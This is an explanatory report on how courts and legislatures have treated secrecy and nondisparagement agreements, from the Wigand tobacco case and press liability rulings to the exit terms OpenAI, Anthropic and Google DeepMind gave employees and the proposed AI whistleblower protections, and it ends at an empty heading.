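The case against Wigand ended without a judgment on whether his agreements were enforceable. On 20 June 1997 the tobacco companies and state attorneys general announced a $368.5 billion settlement of the states' claims, and the National Whistleblower Center's *Jeffrey Wigand* says the suit against him was dismissed as a condition of that settlement. The settlement needed legislation from Congress, and the companies withdrew their support in April 1998, but the suit stayed dismissed.

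Wigand owed this to his value as a witness. Scruggs and Moore had relied on his testimony in Mississippi, and as lead negotiators of the settlement they could ask for his release as part of a much larger bargain. An employee with the same contract but without a state government's support would have had to win in court or negotiate for himself, as Wigand had in 1993.

### What the delay cost

CBS broadcast the full story 185 days after Wallace recorded the interview and 84 days after the redacted programme. The lawyers caused only part of the delay. Bergman had originally hoped to air the story in October or November, and in November he still wanted another month or two to check it. Assuming Wigand would have given his permission, Kaden's intervention delayed the broadcast by between one and four months, depending on which schedule Bergman could have met.

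Meanwhile, other outlets had reported the critical substance of Wigand's testimony by 4 February, according to Frontline. The Journal reported on ammonia compounds 76 days after the interview, and the Daily News published his main allegations a month later. The Journal won a Pulitzer Prize for its tobacco coverage, the award Hewitt had predicted for *60 Minutes*. The delay probably kept few facts from people who followed the news closely. It mainly affected the much larger television audience, which had to wait to see a former tobacco executive make the charges in person.

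The harm to CBS was mostly to its reputation. An unnamed news executive told Carter that some people would say the old *60 Minutes* would not have waited until the Journal "made it safe". Tisch and the departing executives had already collected their money from the sale.

Wigand lost much more. The delay did not cause all his losses, because Brown and Williamson would probably have sued him whenever the interview aired, and his marriage had been in trouble since his dismissal. But it left him facing the risk without the broadcast that was supposed to accompany it. For ten weeks after the Daily News named him, the interview stayed off the air while the company's investigators collected material against him. He received death threats, and in January someone put a bullet in the family's mailbox. Lucretia asked him to leave the house, and he moved into a hotel under another name. Wigand estimated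 that Brown and Williamson spent $20 million on its legal action against him.

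## How have courts treated publishers who use sources bound by secrecy agreements since 1996?

The suit against Wigand ended without any court deciding whether a news organisation could be liable for persuading a source to break a secrecy agreement. In 1998 Chasteen cited a newspaper report that libel specialists knew of no such judgment. Courts have since come much closer to deciding the question, and publishers have usually won, though their sources have fared worse.

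### Wrongs in getting a story

Food Lion's suit against ABC reached a federal appeals court in 1999, four years after a trial judge limited the supermarket chain's damages. In 1992 two ABC producers had used false résumés to get jobs in Food Lion stores, where they filmed with hidden cameras. ABC broadcast footage that appeared to show workers putting new dates on old fish and grinding expired beef with fresh. Food Lion sued over the producers' methods, claiming fraud, trespass and breach of the loyalty that employees owe an employer, but did not sue for libel.

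In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC*, a jury awarded Food Lion $1,400 for fraud, $1 for trespass, $1 for disloyalty and more than $5.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $315,000. In 1999, the Fourth Circuit appeals court rejected the fraud claim, which also eliminated the punitive damages and left ABC owing $2.

Food Lion had also sought compensation for the sales and goodwill it lost after the broadcast. The court refused, relying on *Hustler v. Falwell*, because the company could not collect what were really libel damages without proving actual malice, even though ABC's producers had committed wrongs to get the footage. CBS could have made the same argument against Brown and Williamson, and broadcasters now have an appeals court ruling to support it.

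In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a broadcaster who had obtained his material lawfully. During a pay dispute between a Pennsylvania school board and its teachers, someone illegally recorded a mobile phone call in which a union official talked about blowing off board members' front porches. The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who played it on air. Federal law forbade people to disclose such a recording if they had reason to know it was illegal, and the Court assumed that Vopper had reason to know.

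Six of the nine justices ruled for Vopper. They held that "a stranger's illegal conduct" does not remove First Amendment protection from speech about a matter of public concern. The Court stressed that he had played no part in the interception and had obtained the tape lawfully. Two of the six wrote separately that they supported only a narrow ruling, partly because the officials had discussed violence, so *Bartnicki* may not cover every leak.

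*Bartnicki* fits the Wall Street Journal's position in 1996 better than CBS's. As long as the Journal had not arranged the leak of Wigand's deposition, it could have claimed the same protection as Vopper. But Brown and Williamson would have alleged that CBS had caused the breach.

In *Seminole Tribe of Florida v. Times Publishing* (2001), a Florida appeals court considered a claim more like that one. Reporters had obtained confidential information about the tribe's casinos, and the tribe sued them for interfering with its relationship with its employees. The court held that the tribe had not shown an improper motive, because the reporters had used routine methods to obtain and publish truthful information.

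### When the source is a paid partner

The Mexican-American singer Jenni Rivera died in a plane crash in December 2012. Her family's company asked people close to her to sign nondisclosure agreements, and said that her former manager, Pete Salgado, signed one in September 2013. In 2016 he worked with two production companies on a television series based on his unpublished manuscript about her. The Spanish-language network Univision agreed that May to broadcast the series.

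The company sent the producers a copy of the agreement on 3 June. Salgado said his signature was a forgery, and the producers continued with the series. They paid him, made him an executive producer and advertised his access to Rivera's secrets. The company sued them in September and sent Univision a copy of the agreement the same day. Univision began broadcasting the series in January 2017, and the company then sued the network too.

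In *Jenni Rivera Enterprises v. Latin World Entertainment Holdings* (2019), a California appeals court let the case against the producers continue but ended the one against Univision. The producers argued that they did not know about Salgado's secrecy agreement when they started. The court answered that Salgado had a continuing duty of silence, so every new disclosure could be a new breach, and the producers had kept paying him after the letter about the agreement arrived.

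The producers had asked the court to throw the case out early under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants quickly dispose of weak suits over their speech. To proceed, Rivera's company had to show only that its claims had "minimal merit", so the ruling was not a finding that the producers were liable.

Univision signed its contract before it knew about the agreement. After learning of the agreement, it kept paying licence fees to a production company and promoting Salgado's part in the series. The court held that even if this was interference, it was not wrongful enough for Univision to lose First Amendment protection.

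The producers and the broadcaster, Univision, fared differently partly because of the arguments they had chosen. Univision had relied on the First Amendment in the trial court, but the producers had neither done so nor claimed that their conduct was justified. The judges therefore never decided whether the Constitution would have protected the producers as well.

They also left open whether inducing someone to break a contract is a wrong that the press has no right to commit in pursuit of a story. An earlier California decision had protected "routine" reporting techniques, including asking people for confidential information and even persuading them to give it. Rivera's company argued that paying for a breach is not routine. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, noted that the court later made its decision binding precedent in California, and summarised it as holding that the First Amendment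 "sometimes" limits liability.

CBS's position in 1995 partly resembled each defendant's. Like the producers, CBS dealt directly with its source, Wigand, and knew about his secrecy agreement before interviewing him. But it had not paid him for the interview, and it would certainly have raised a First Amendment defense.

### Trump against the New York Times

Donald Trump's suit against the New York Times is the closest test so far of how courts treat ordinary reporting that relies on a source bound by a secrecy agreement. In 2018 the paper published an investigation of his family's taxes, which won a Pulitzer Prize. The investigation drew on financial records from his niece Mary Trump, who had signed a confidential settlement in 2001 after a dispute over her grandfather's estate. In September 2021 Trump sued her, the newspaper and three of its reporters (Trump, 2021). He sought judgment against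 them "jointly and severally", which would have let him collect the full amount from any one of them.

Justice Robert Reed, a New York trial judge, dismissed the claims against the Times and its reporters in May 2023. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the reporters had persuaded Mary Trump to disclose tax returns from the earlier litigation, which her lawyers were still holding under the settlement's secrecy clause. Reed ruled that the First Amendment right to gather news protected the reporters. He added that the claims would have failed under New York's tortious interference law even without the First Amendment.

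He also held that New York's anti-SLAPP law applies to suits over newsgathering as well as to libel. The following January, MLRC's *New York Times Awarded Nearly $400,000 in Trump Suit* (2024) reported that the newspaper had been awarded that sum in legal fees. A publisher that can recover its fees has less reason to drop a story because a lawsuit would be expensive to win. But fee awards don't protect against the danger that worried CBS most, a huge verdict followed by an appeal bond.

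On this question, the Times case is better evidence than *Jenni Rivera* because the reporters sought out a source who had promised secrecy and persuaded her to talk. Reed did not excuse them on the ground that she had volunteered, so his ruling supports Kovner's view that journalists may ask such a source to talk. But Reed was a single trial judge, and other judges, even in New York, are free to reject his decision.

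Mary Trump remained in the case. Law&Crime, a legal news site, reported that an appeals court let the contract claim against her continue because it had "a substantial basis in law". She replied that the family had tricked her into signing by giving false values for some of the assets. Reed refused to make her uncle hand over documents about those values. On 30 April 2026, five judges of the New York Appellate Division unanimously reversed him in *Trump v. Trump*, holding that she was entitled to evidence that might support her defence.

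Within weeks the two sides told Reed that they had settled. Law&Crime's *Donald Trump appears ready to wave the white flag* quotes their filing, in which they said they expected to dismiss the case permanently once they had met certain conditions. The Times had been a defendant for about twenty months, and Mary Trump for more than four and a half years. A settlement means that, as in Wigand's case, no court will decide whether her promise was enforceable.

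A court had already treated her and her publisher differently over her memoir. In 2020 her uncle Robert Trump cited the same settlement to try to stop the book, and a judge temporarily restrained both her and Simon & Schuster. An appeals judge soon lifted the order against the publisher, which had not agreed to give up any First Amendment rights, but left the order against her in place. The trial court lifted that order about two weeks later.

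### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams has been under a similar order for much longer. She was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company fired her in August 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir in which she accused the company's executives of misconduct and of trying to win favour with the Chinese government.

Wynn-Williams's severance agreement contained a nondisparagement clause covering "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and its staff, as quoted in her *Complaint* against Meta (Wynn-Williams, 2026). By her account, she had to sign to recover more than $300,000 in business expenses and to keep health cover for herself and two young children, while she was still suffering complications from childbirth. Wigand had also signed to keep health cover. Meta's lawyers stress that she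 accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

The agreement also required the two sides to settle disputes by arbitration, a private process in which a paid arbitrator takes the place of a judge. Meta began an arbitration on 7 March 2025 and asked for an emergency order against the author and her publishers. The arbitrator ruled five days later without hearing from Wynn-Williams, who says Meta avoided contacting her in ways it knew would work. He granted the order against her but refused to stop the book, because the publishers had not signed the severance agreement and he had no power over them.

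*Careless People* became a number one bestseller in the United States while its author could not promote it. The order barred her from "amplifying any further disparaging or detrimental comments", according to the Free Speech Union's *Facebook silences former employee at Hay Festival*. PEN America, a writers' organisation, pointed out that the order applied whether or not her allegations were true. Meta calls the book inaccurate but has not sued for libel, which would require it to address whether the allegations are true, whereas it can win under the nondisparagement clause without doing so.

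PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the clause, along with compensatory and punitive damages and some of the proceeds of the book. In March 2026 Meta also asked for $1,500 for each violation of the emergency order and for Wynn-Williams's income from events she had attended. Wynn-Williams says she has never mentioned Meta or the book at these events. By her account, Meta argues that she promotes the book whenever she draws attention to herself.

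This seems to have affected people who never signed anything. On 31 May 2026 she sat on stage at the Hay literary festival in Wales for an hour without speaking, on her lawyer's advice. The Free Speech Union reports that the festival removed the book from its shop because of the legal threat, although the arbitrator had refused to ban it. The Nerve published a letter her own lawyers had sent the festival the day before, asking for help with her appearance, so the organisers may have been trying to protect her. Currier (2026) quotes the Guardian's report that the book's sales in Britain rose by more than 300% the following week.

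Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026. In her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she calls the arbitrator's order an unconstitutional prior restraint. The obvious difficulty is that the First Amendment limits the government, and here a private arbitrator was enforcing a private contract. She answers that a federal court may cancel an arbitrator's order if no court could have issued it. Meta can reply that she agreed to be silent, and courts often enforce such promises. Her claim that the order goes beyond what she signed looks easier to win, because it doesn't depend on treating an arbitrator as part of the government.

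She also relies on a federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid arbitration clauses they signed before the dispute arose. She says her supervisor harassed her. To use the law, she has to persuade the court that the case over the memoir is related to that harassment, and that an agreement she signed when she left counts as one made before the dispute.

Meta says she broke her agreement and filled the book with inaccuracies (Fortune, 2026). At a hearing in August, the company argued that she had agreed to arbitrate disputes like this one.

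The order still applied on 26 November 2026, when Sarah Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell lecture in London. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* describes how she had to avoid discussing her own book directly. She called a dispute with a large company "one person against a building full of lawyers". She spoke more freely about artificial intelligence, according to a summary of the Guardian's coverage in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). She said that the technology industry had "learned to buy silence by contract", and that the public was relying on the people the industry had silenced to warn about its most dangerous product. She also asked the British government to make its planned limits on nondisclosure agreements retrospective. Meta repeated that the book contained false claims and called her lawsuit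 a ploy to sell more copies.

### Where publishers are still exposed

None of these courts made a news organisation pay damages for asking a source to break a promise of secrecy. A publisher that uses ordinary reporting methods to get truthful information on a matter of public concern now has a strong defence in much of the country, and a secrecy agreement it never signed usually cannot stop it from publishing. The publisher is still liable for its own trespasses and other wrongs, although *Food Lion* limits the damages a company can collect for them.

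The strength of the defence varies by state. New York's trial judges have protected reporters under both the Constitution and ordinary tort law, and the Times recovered its legal fees. In Florida, under the *Seminole* ruling, the company had to prove an improper motive. California is less predictable. A plaintiff there need not show that the interference was wrongful in any other way, and a defendant who wants to justify it must raise the point, which the Rivera producers failed to do. None of these state rulings would bind a court in another state, such as Kentucky.

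The largest gap in these cases concerns payments to sources. *Jenni Rivera* is the only one in which a court looked closely at money paid to the source, and the payments helped the plaintiff in two ways. They were evidence that the producers had induced Salgado to talk. They also helped to show that the producers had caused the breach, because the judges thought he most likely would not have kept cooperating without the money. A news organisation that pays for an interview would face the same question about causation, and would have to rely on the First Amendment argument that the producers neglected, which might not succeed.

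Book publishers routinely pay authors, so a suit by Meta against the publishers of *Careless People* could have tested that argument. Meta is not known to have sued them, but it is seeking the book's proceeds from Wynn-Williams.

None of these courts has had to rule on an indemnity against contract damages. Wigand's lawyer asked CBS for one in 1995, and it would be even harder to defend.

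## What have AI companies asked departing employees to sign?

To punish Wigand for talking, Brown and Williamson had to stop his benefits or take him to court. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a simpler method until May 2024. It paid its staff partly in equity. Its exit papers threatened to cancel equity that departing employees had already earned (an equity clawback) if they refused to promise silence or later broke the promise. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024 and published some of the company's documents five days later.

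### How OpenAI's exit terms worked

OpenAI was then a for-profit business controlled by a nonprofit, and it gave employees "units" that entitled them to a share of future profits. Business Insider notes that technology workers often accept lower starting salaries in return for equity, which can make up most of their pay. Employees earned the units gradually, so vested units were payment for work already done. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) reproduces the opening of Piper's second story, where she wrote that threatening to take back vested equity was fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

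Departing employees received a letter about their vested units. According to the blogger Hasnain, who quotes Piper's second story, the letter said that to keep the units, "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days". This was a general release, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. The employment contract had mentioned a general release, so employees might have expected to give up, for example, the right to sue over an unpaid bonus.

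The papers OpenAI sent went much further. A nondisparagement clause barred former employees from criticising the company for life. A nondisclosure provision covered the agreement itself, so even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Piper reported that anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

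The secrecy made the ban on criticism more effective. A former employee who turned down an interview could not explain why, and people still working at OpenAI had no easy way to learn what they would have to sign. Several senior staff had just resigned when Piper's first story appeared, and outsiders were guessing why because no former employees were talking.

The limit for keeping the units was 60 days, but departing employees often had less time to decide. The blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that the papers expired after seven days in two cases that Piper reviewed. Anyone who wanted legal advice had to find a lawyer within the week or let the offer lapse and hope for another before the 60 days ran out.

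Most gave in, but one man refused to sign the first version and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. The units did not trade on a stock exchange, so holders depended on the company to arrange occasional sales to investors. Someone shut out of those sales would still own the units but might be unable to sell them for years. OpenAI could therefore promise never to cancel anyone's equity and still have a way to punish critics.

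Departing employees promised lifelong silence, and in return they mainly got to keep what they had already earned. Wigand had made much the same complaint about his second agreement with Brown and Williamson.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, a more advanced form of AI. Quartz reports that he gave up his equity so he could criticise OpenAI openly. The equity was worth nearly $2 million by one account.

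Because Kokotajlo had never agreed to keep the exit terms secret, he could say publicly that he had turned them down. Refusing them also left him free to say that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly. He presumably still had the ordinary confidentiality duties he had accepted as an employee, which would have barred him from publishing OpenAI's technical secrets as evidence.

### What OpenAI's executives knew

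The day after Piper's first story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign a separation or nondisparagement agreement. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said he was embarrassed by it: "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

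If OpenAI never took anyone's equity, Kokotajlo had accepted the loss of his units but OpenAI had not actually cancelled them. The threat would still have been harmful, because the people who signed could not have known that OpenAI would never carry it out. A company that frightens nearly everyone into signing rarely needs to cancel any equity.

Altman's claim that he did not know is harder to accept. Piper's second story included incorporation documents for the company that held OpenAI's equity, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023. The documents gave OpenAI broad power to take back units or block their sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and the vice-president in charge of personnel had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisclosure agreement.

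Altman's signature shows that he approved the company's power over former employees' equity thirteen months before he said he had not known. It doesn't show that he knew how staff were using that power when people left, and chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading them closely. Gizmodo slightly overstated this evidence when it wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the letter he signed stated the threat in one plain sentence.

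Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote. Kokotajlo left around the time the team noticed it. By Kwon's account, OpenAI knew about the problem for several weeks, but it did not publicly withdraw the threat until Vox reported it.

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, told the court that Altman had lied to employees about what he knew. The signed documents are still the best evidence, however, and they are consistent with either dishonesty or carelessness on Altman's part.

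### The withdrawal and its exception

OpenAI then announced it was releasing former employees from their nondisparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual provision is one in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. OpenAI said it was rewriting its exit documents too.

The exception has some logic, since OpenAI could not fairly release employees from their side of a mutual agreement and then decide alone what happened to its own side. But it could have released them and still kept its promise to them. The people with mutual clauses were probably those with enough bargaining power to negotiate, such as senior staff, who would also have known the most about the company's decisions. OpenAI did not say how many people the exception covered.

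OpenAI emailed some former employees to release them from their non-disparagement agreements, but few confirmed publicly that they were free. This prompted an online post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which compared their situation to that of internet companies receiving secret government demands for customers' data. Some of those companies had published a statement that they had never received such a demand. If one arrived, they could legally delete the statement, and attentive readers would understand. Former OpenAI employees could similarly announce that they were under no restriction, making others' silence more noticeable. That silence would still be weak evidence of a restriction, because many people who are free to criticise a former employer prefer not to.

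### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Piper's first story, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Time counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. He had previously worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

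The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems that outsiders do not. The companies had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments could supervise the companies properly, the signatories wrote, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies.

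"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" first asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity. That would have ruled out OpenAI's threats to cancel former employees' equity units or block their sale. The request covered only criticism about risks, so it would not have protected a complaint about pay or a bullying manager.

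The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They asked companies to let staff discuss risks in public if they protected trade secrets.

In their last and most ambitious demand, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. They accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but wrote that until then employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

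A company could reasonably object that this leaves an employee to judge whether the process is adequate and whether it has failed. An employee could mistake an honest disagreement for a failure and publish something dangerous or commercially valuable. But the other demands would achieve much less without the last one. A former researcher could call a company reckless but could not reveal the test result that had convinced him. Wigand could not have made his case against Brown and Williamson under such a limit.

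### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic had used nondisparagement clauses too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He also said that people who had signed one were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns.

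If McCandlish's account is right, these terms put much less pressure on people than OpenAI's did. Employees who refused them gave up severance, while those who refused OpenAI's terms risked losing money they had already earned. But McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose that they had signed. His promise about old agreements also covered only safety-related criticism.

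The agreement that Meta is still enforcing against Sarah Wynn-Williams dates from 2017, and she worked on public policy, so it is not good evidence of what Meta asks of its AI researchers now.

### The dispute at Google DeepMind

At Google DeepMind in London, the clause was in the contract employees signed when they joined. It drew wide attention in autumn 2026 because of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked there since May 2023 on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently.

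Liguori objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. In April 2026 Google also agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that more than 600 employees had petitioned Google's chief executive against working with the Pentagon. Liguori stopped work after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her protest against what Google was already doing with the departures of other researchers, who had left AI companies because they feared the technology might one day turn against humanity.

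She then told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, and that she had decided to ignore it. She had long been prepared to be fired for her activism, but she told Breese that "being sued by Google is different".

Much of what Liguori criticised was already public. She had not worked on either contract, and newspapers had reported on both. A nondisclosure agreement would hardly have stopped her from saying that Google should not sell AI to armies, because she could say it without revealing a secret, but a nondisparagement clause can forbid stating that kind of opinion. Wigand was in nearly the opposite position, because his charges came from inside knowledge.

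After she spoke out, colleagues checked their contracts and found similar lifetime clauses, according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026). Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised the clause openly and others posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *1984*.

The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. It relied on one employment contract and interviews with two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The ban in that contract continued after the employee left and had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the Post's report. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're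 Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) adds that many people had accepted the clause as a condition of being hired.

Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers. Breese says Google employees sign it, but the Post's evidence concerned staff in Britain. None of these accounts mentions a threat to anyone's equity, so Google would apparently have to sue a former employee to punish criticism, as Brown and Williamson did with Wigand.

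A Google executive told the British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. A spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the part that extended the ban beyond employment, but only from contracts for new employees. These contracts apparently still forbid public criticism by current employees.

Breese's report credits Liguori with helping to force Google to reverse its position. She may have helped bring about the executive's assurance, which came within two weeks of her resignation. Her influence on the new contracts is less clear, because Google did not say exactly when it had changed them. Google also presented its policy towards former employees as existing practice, not a concession.

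The staff want Google to delete the clause from the contracts they have already signed. An executive's assurance is worth less to them, because later managers might change their minds, and anyone deciding whether to speak to a journalist has to consider what the company could do ten years from now. One employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

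There could be a more innocent explanation, since changing many signed contracts takes time and a company's lawyers may dislike reopening them. But Google could give up its rights under the clause by sending each person a short letter, without renegotiating anything. If it really never intends to enforce the clause against former employees, it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

The A.V. Club describes the contracts as prohibiting researchers from sharing what they know about the dangers of AI, which doesn't distinguish criticism from the disclosure of secrets. Without the nondisparagement clause, a researcher could call a Google product dangerous, but confidentiality terms could still prevent him from publishing unreleased test results to prove it.

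### Why companies want these terms

An employer that pays severance wants a general release so that the recipient won't then sue. A nondisparagement clause extends this protection to public disputes. A former employee may be angry about being fired, and the company often can't answer an accusation fully without revealing personnel records or commercial secrets. It may also worry about how a dispute would affect recruitment and investors.

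Spider's Web points out that criticising an employer does not make an employee impartial, and that the employee may misjudge a risk or lack the wider context. Google says that it has always encouraged "open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and that staff can raise concerns through internal channels. Those channels let an employee ask a manager to fix a problem, but they do not help an employee who thinks the public should know about it.

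These reasons do not justify what OpenAI did. Nondisclosure agreements already protect trade secrets, and a company worried about angry former employees could pay them to stay silent for a year or two and let them disclose that they had signed. OpenAI didn't defend its terms once they became public. Kwon's account suggests that lawyers gave the company more power than it needed and nobody reviewed the clause afterward, which is believable for a clause from 2019. His account is a poor explanation for the seven-day deadlines, or for the decision to threaten a man's right to sell his equity after he had found a lawyer.

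## Which laws now limit these agreements, and do they cover talking to the press?

American law limits these agreements mainly by protecting people who report to the government, and it gives much less protection to people who talk to journalists. A departing AI researcher may therefore be free to tell a regulator something that would breach the contract if said in an interview. European Union and British law protect some disclosures to the press, under strict conditions.

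### Regulators

One of the strongest American rules covers reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments. Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. The SEC can punish a company for imposing an agreement that restricts these reports, without showing that it kept any employee silent.

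Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty. The rule also applies to privately held companies, such as the energy company Monolith Resources, which the SEC fined $225,000 in 2023 for making departing staff give up any reward for reporting to the SEC.

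In July 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that their company had broken the same rule. They said its agreements required staff to give up whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said the nondisparagement clause made no exception for reports to the SEC, and they asked the agency to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports. The complaint about rewards closely resembled the Monolith case. Two years later, Sayidali and colleagues praised the SEC's enforcement but mentioned no action against OpenAI.

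The rule covers only possible securities violations. An employee of an AI company could use it if, for example, the company had misled investors about its technology. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* makes a similar point about existing securities whistleblower law. The rule would not cover a report about a dangerous model that the company had described honestly to investors.

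The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers more subjects. It gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality contracts with employees and contractors. An employer that leaves it out can still sue, but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the act. The immunity provision does not mention claims for breach of contract.

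California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies specifically to AI. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making or enforcing a contract that prevents employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

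*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, says it is unclear whether the law's protections for AI company staff cover a substantial share of them or just the safety team. These protections exclude contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. All employees can report violations of SB 53 itself under California's general whistleblower law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's own lawsuit is a greater threat to a large AI company.

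### Courts and legislatures

A subpoena generally overrides a private promise of silence, as it did for Wigand in Mississippi. Someone who approaches a court or a legislator without a subpoena has less legal protection. The 2016 immunity lets a person include a trade secret in a lawsuit, but only in a document filed under seal.

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who took a concern to any member or committee of Congress, even without a subpoena. It would also cover reports to regulators and law enforcement. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May with five co-sponsors from both parties.

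Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the secretary had not decided within 180 days. The remedies would include getting the job back and twice the lost pay, with interest. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not insist on arbitration first.

The text doesn't mention equity. It forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", which might cover cancelling a former employee's units, but a court would have to decide. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think an employee could probably recover vested equity, but that the law on unvested equity is unsettled. They cite self-reported figures in which equity makes up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic. At those proportions, if a court doubled only the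 salary, the award would roughly equal an engineer's normal total pay.

The bill would also do less than Rule 21F-17 to stop companies from writing intimidating contracts. It would prevent an employer from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who made a protected report, but it wouldn't penalize the employer for giving staff the agreement. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's rule because people who wrongly believe a clause binds them won't report. SB 53 already forbids such contracts for the employees it covers.

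In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Cooper and Burke (2026) wrote in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, that the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. The amendment was therefore not yet law at that point, whether or not either version included it.

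Other proposals are at an earlier stage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act includes whistleblower protections and a clause that would restrict the states for three years. On 9 October 2026, three members of the House introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

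### Managers and colleagues

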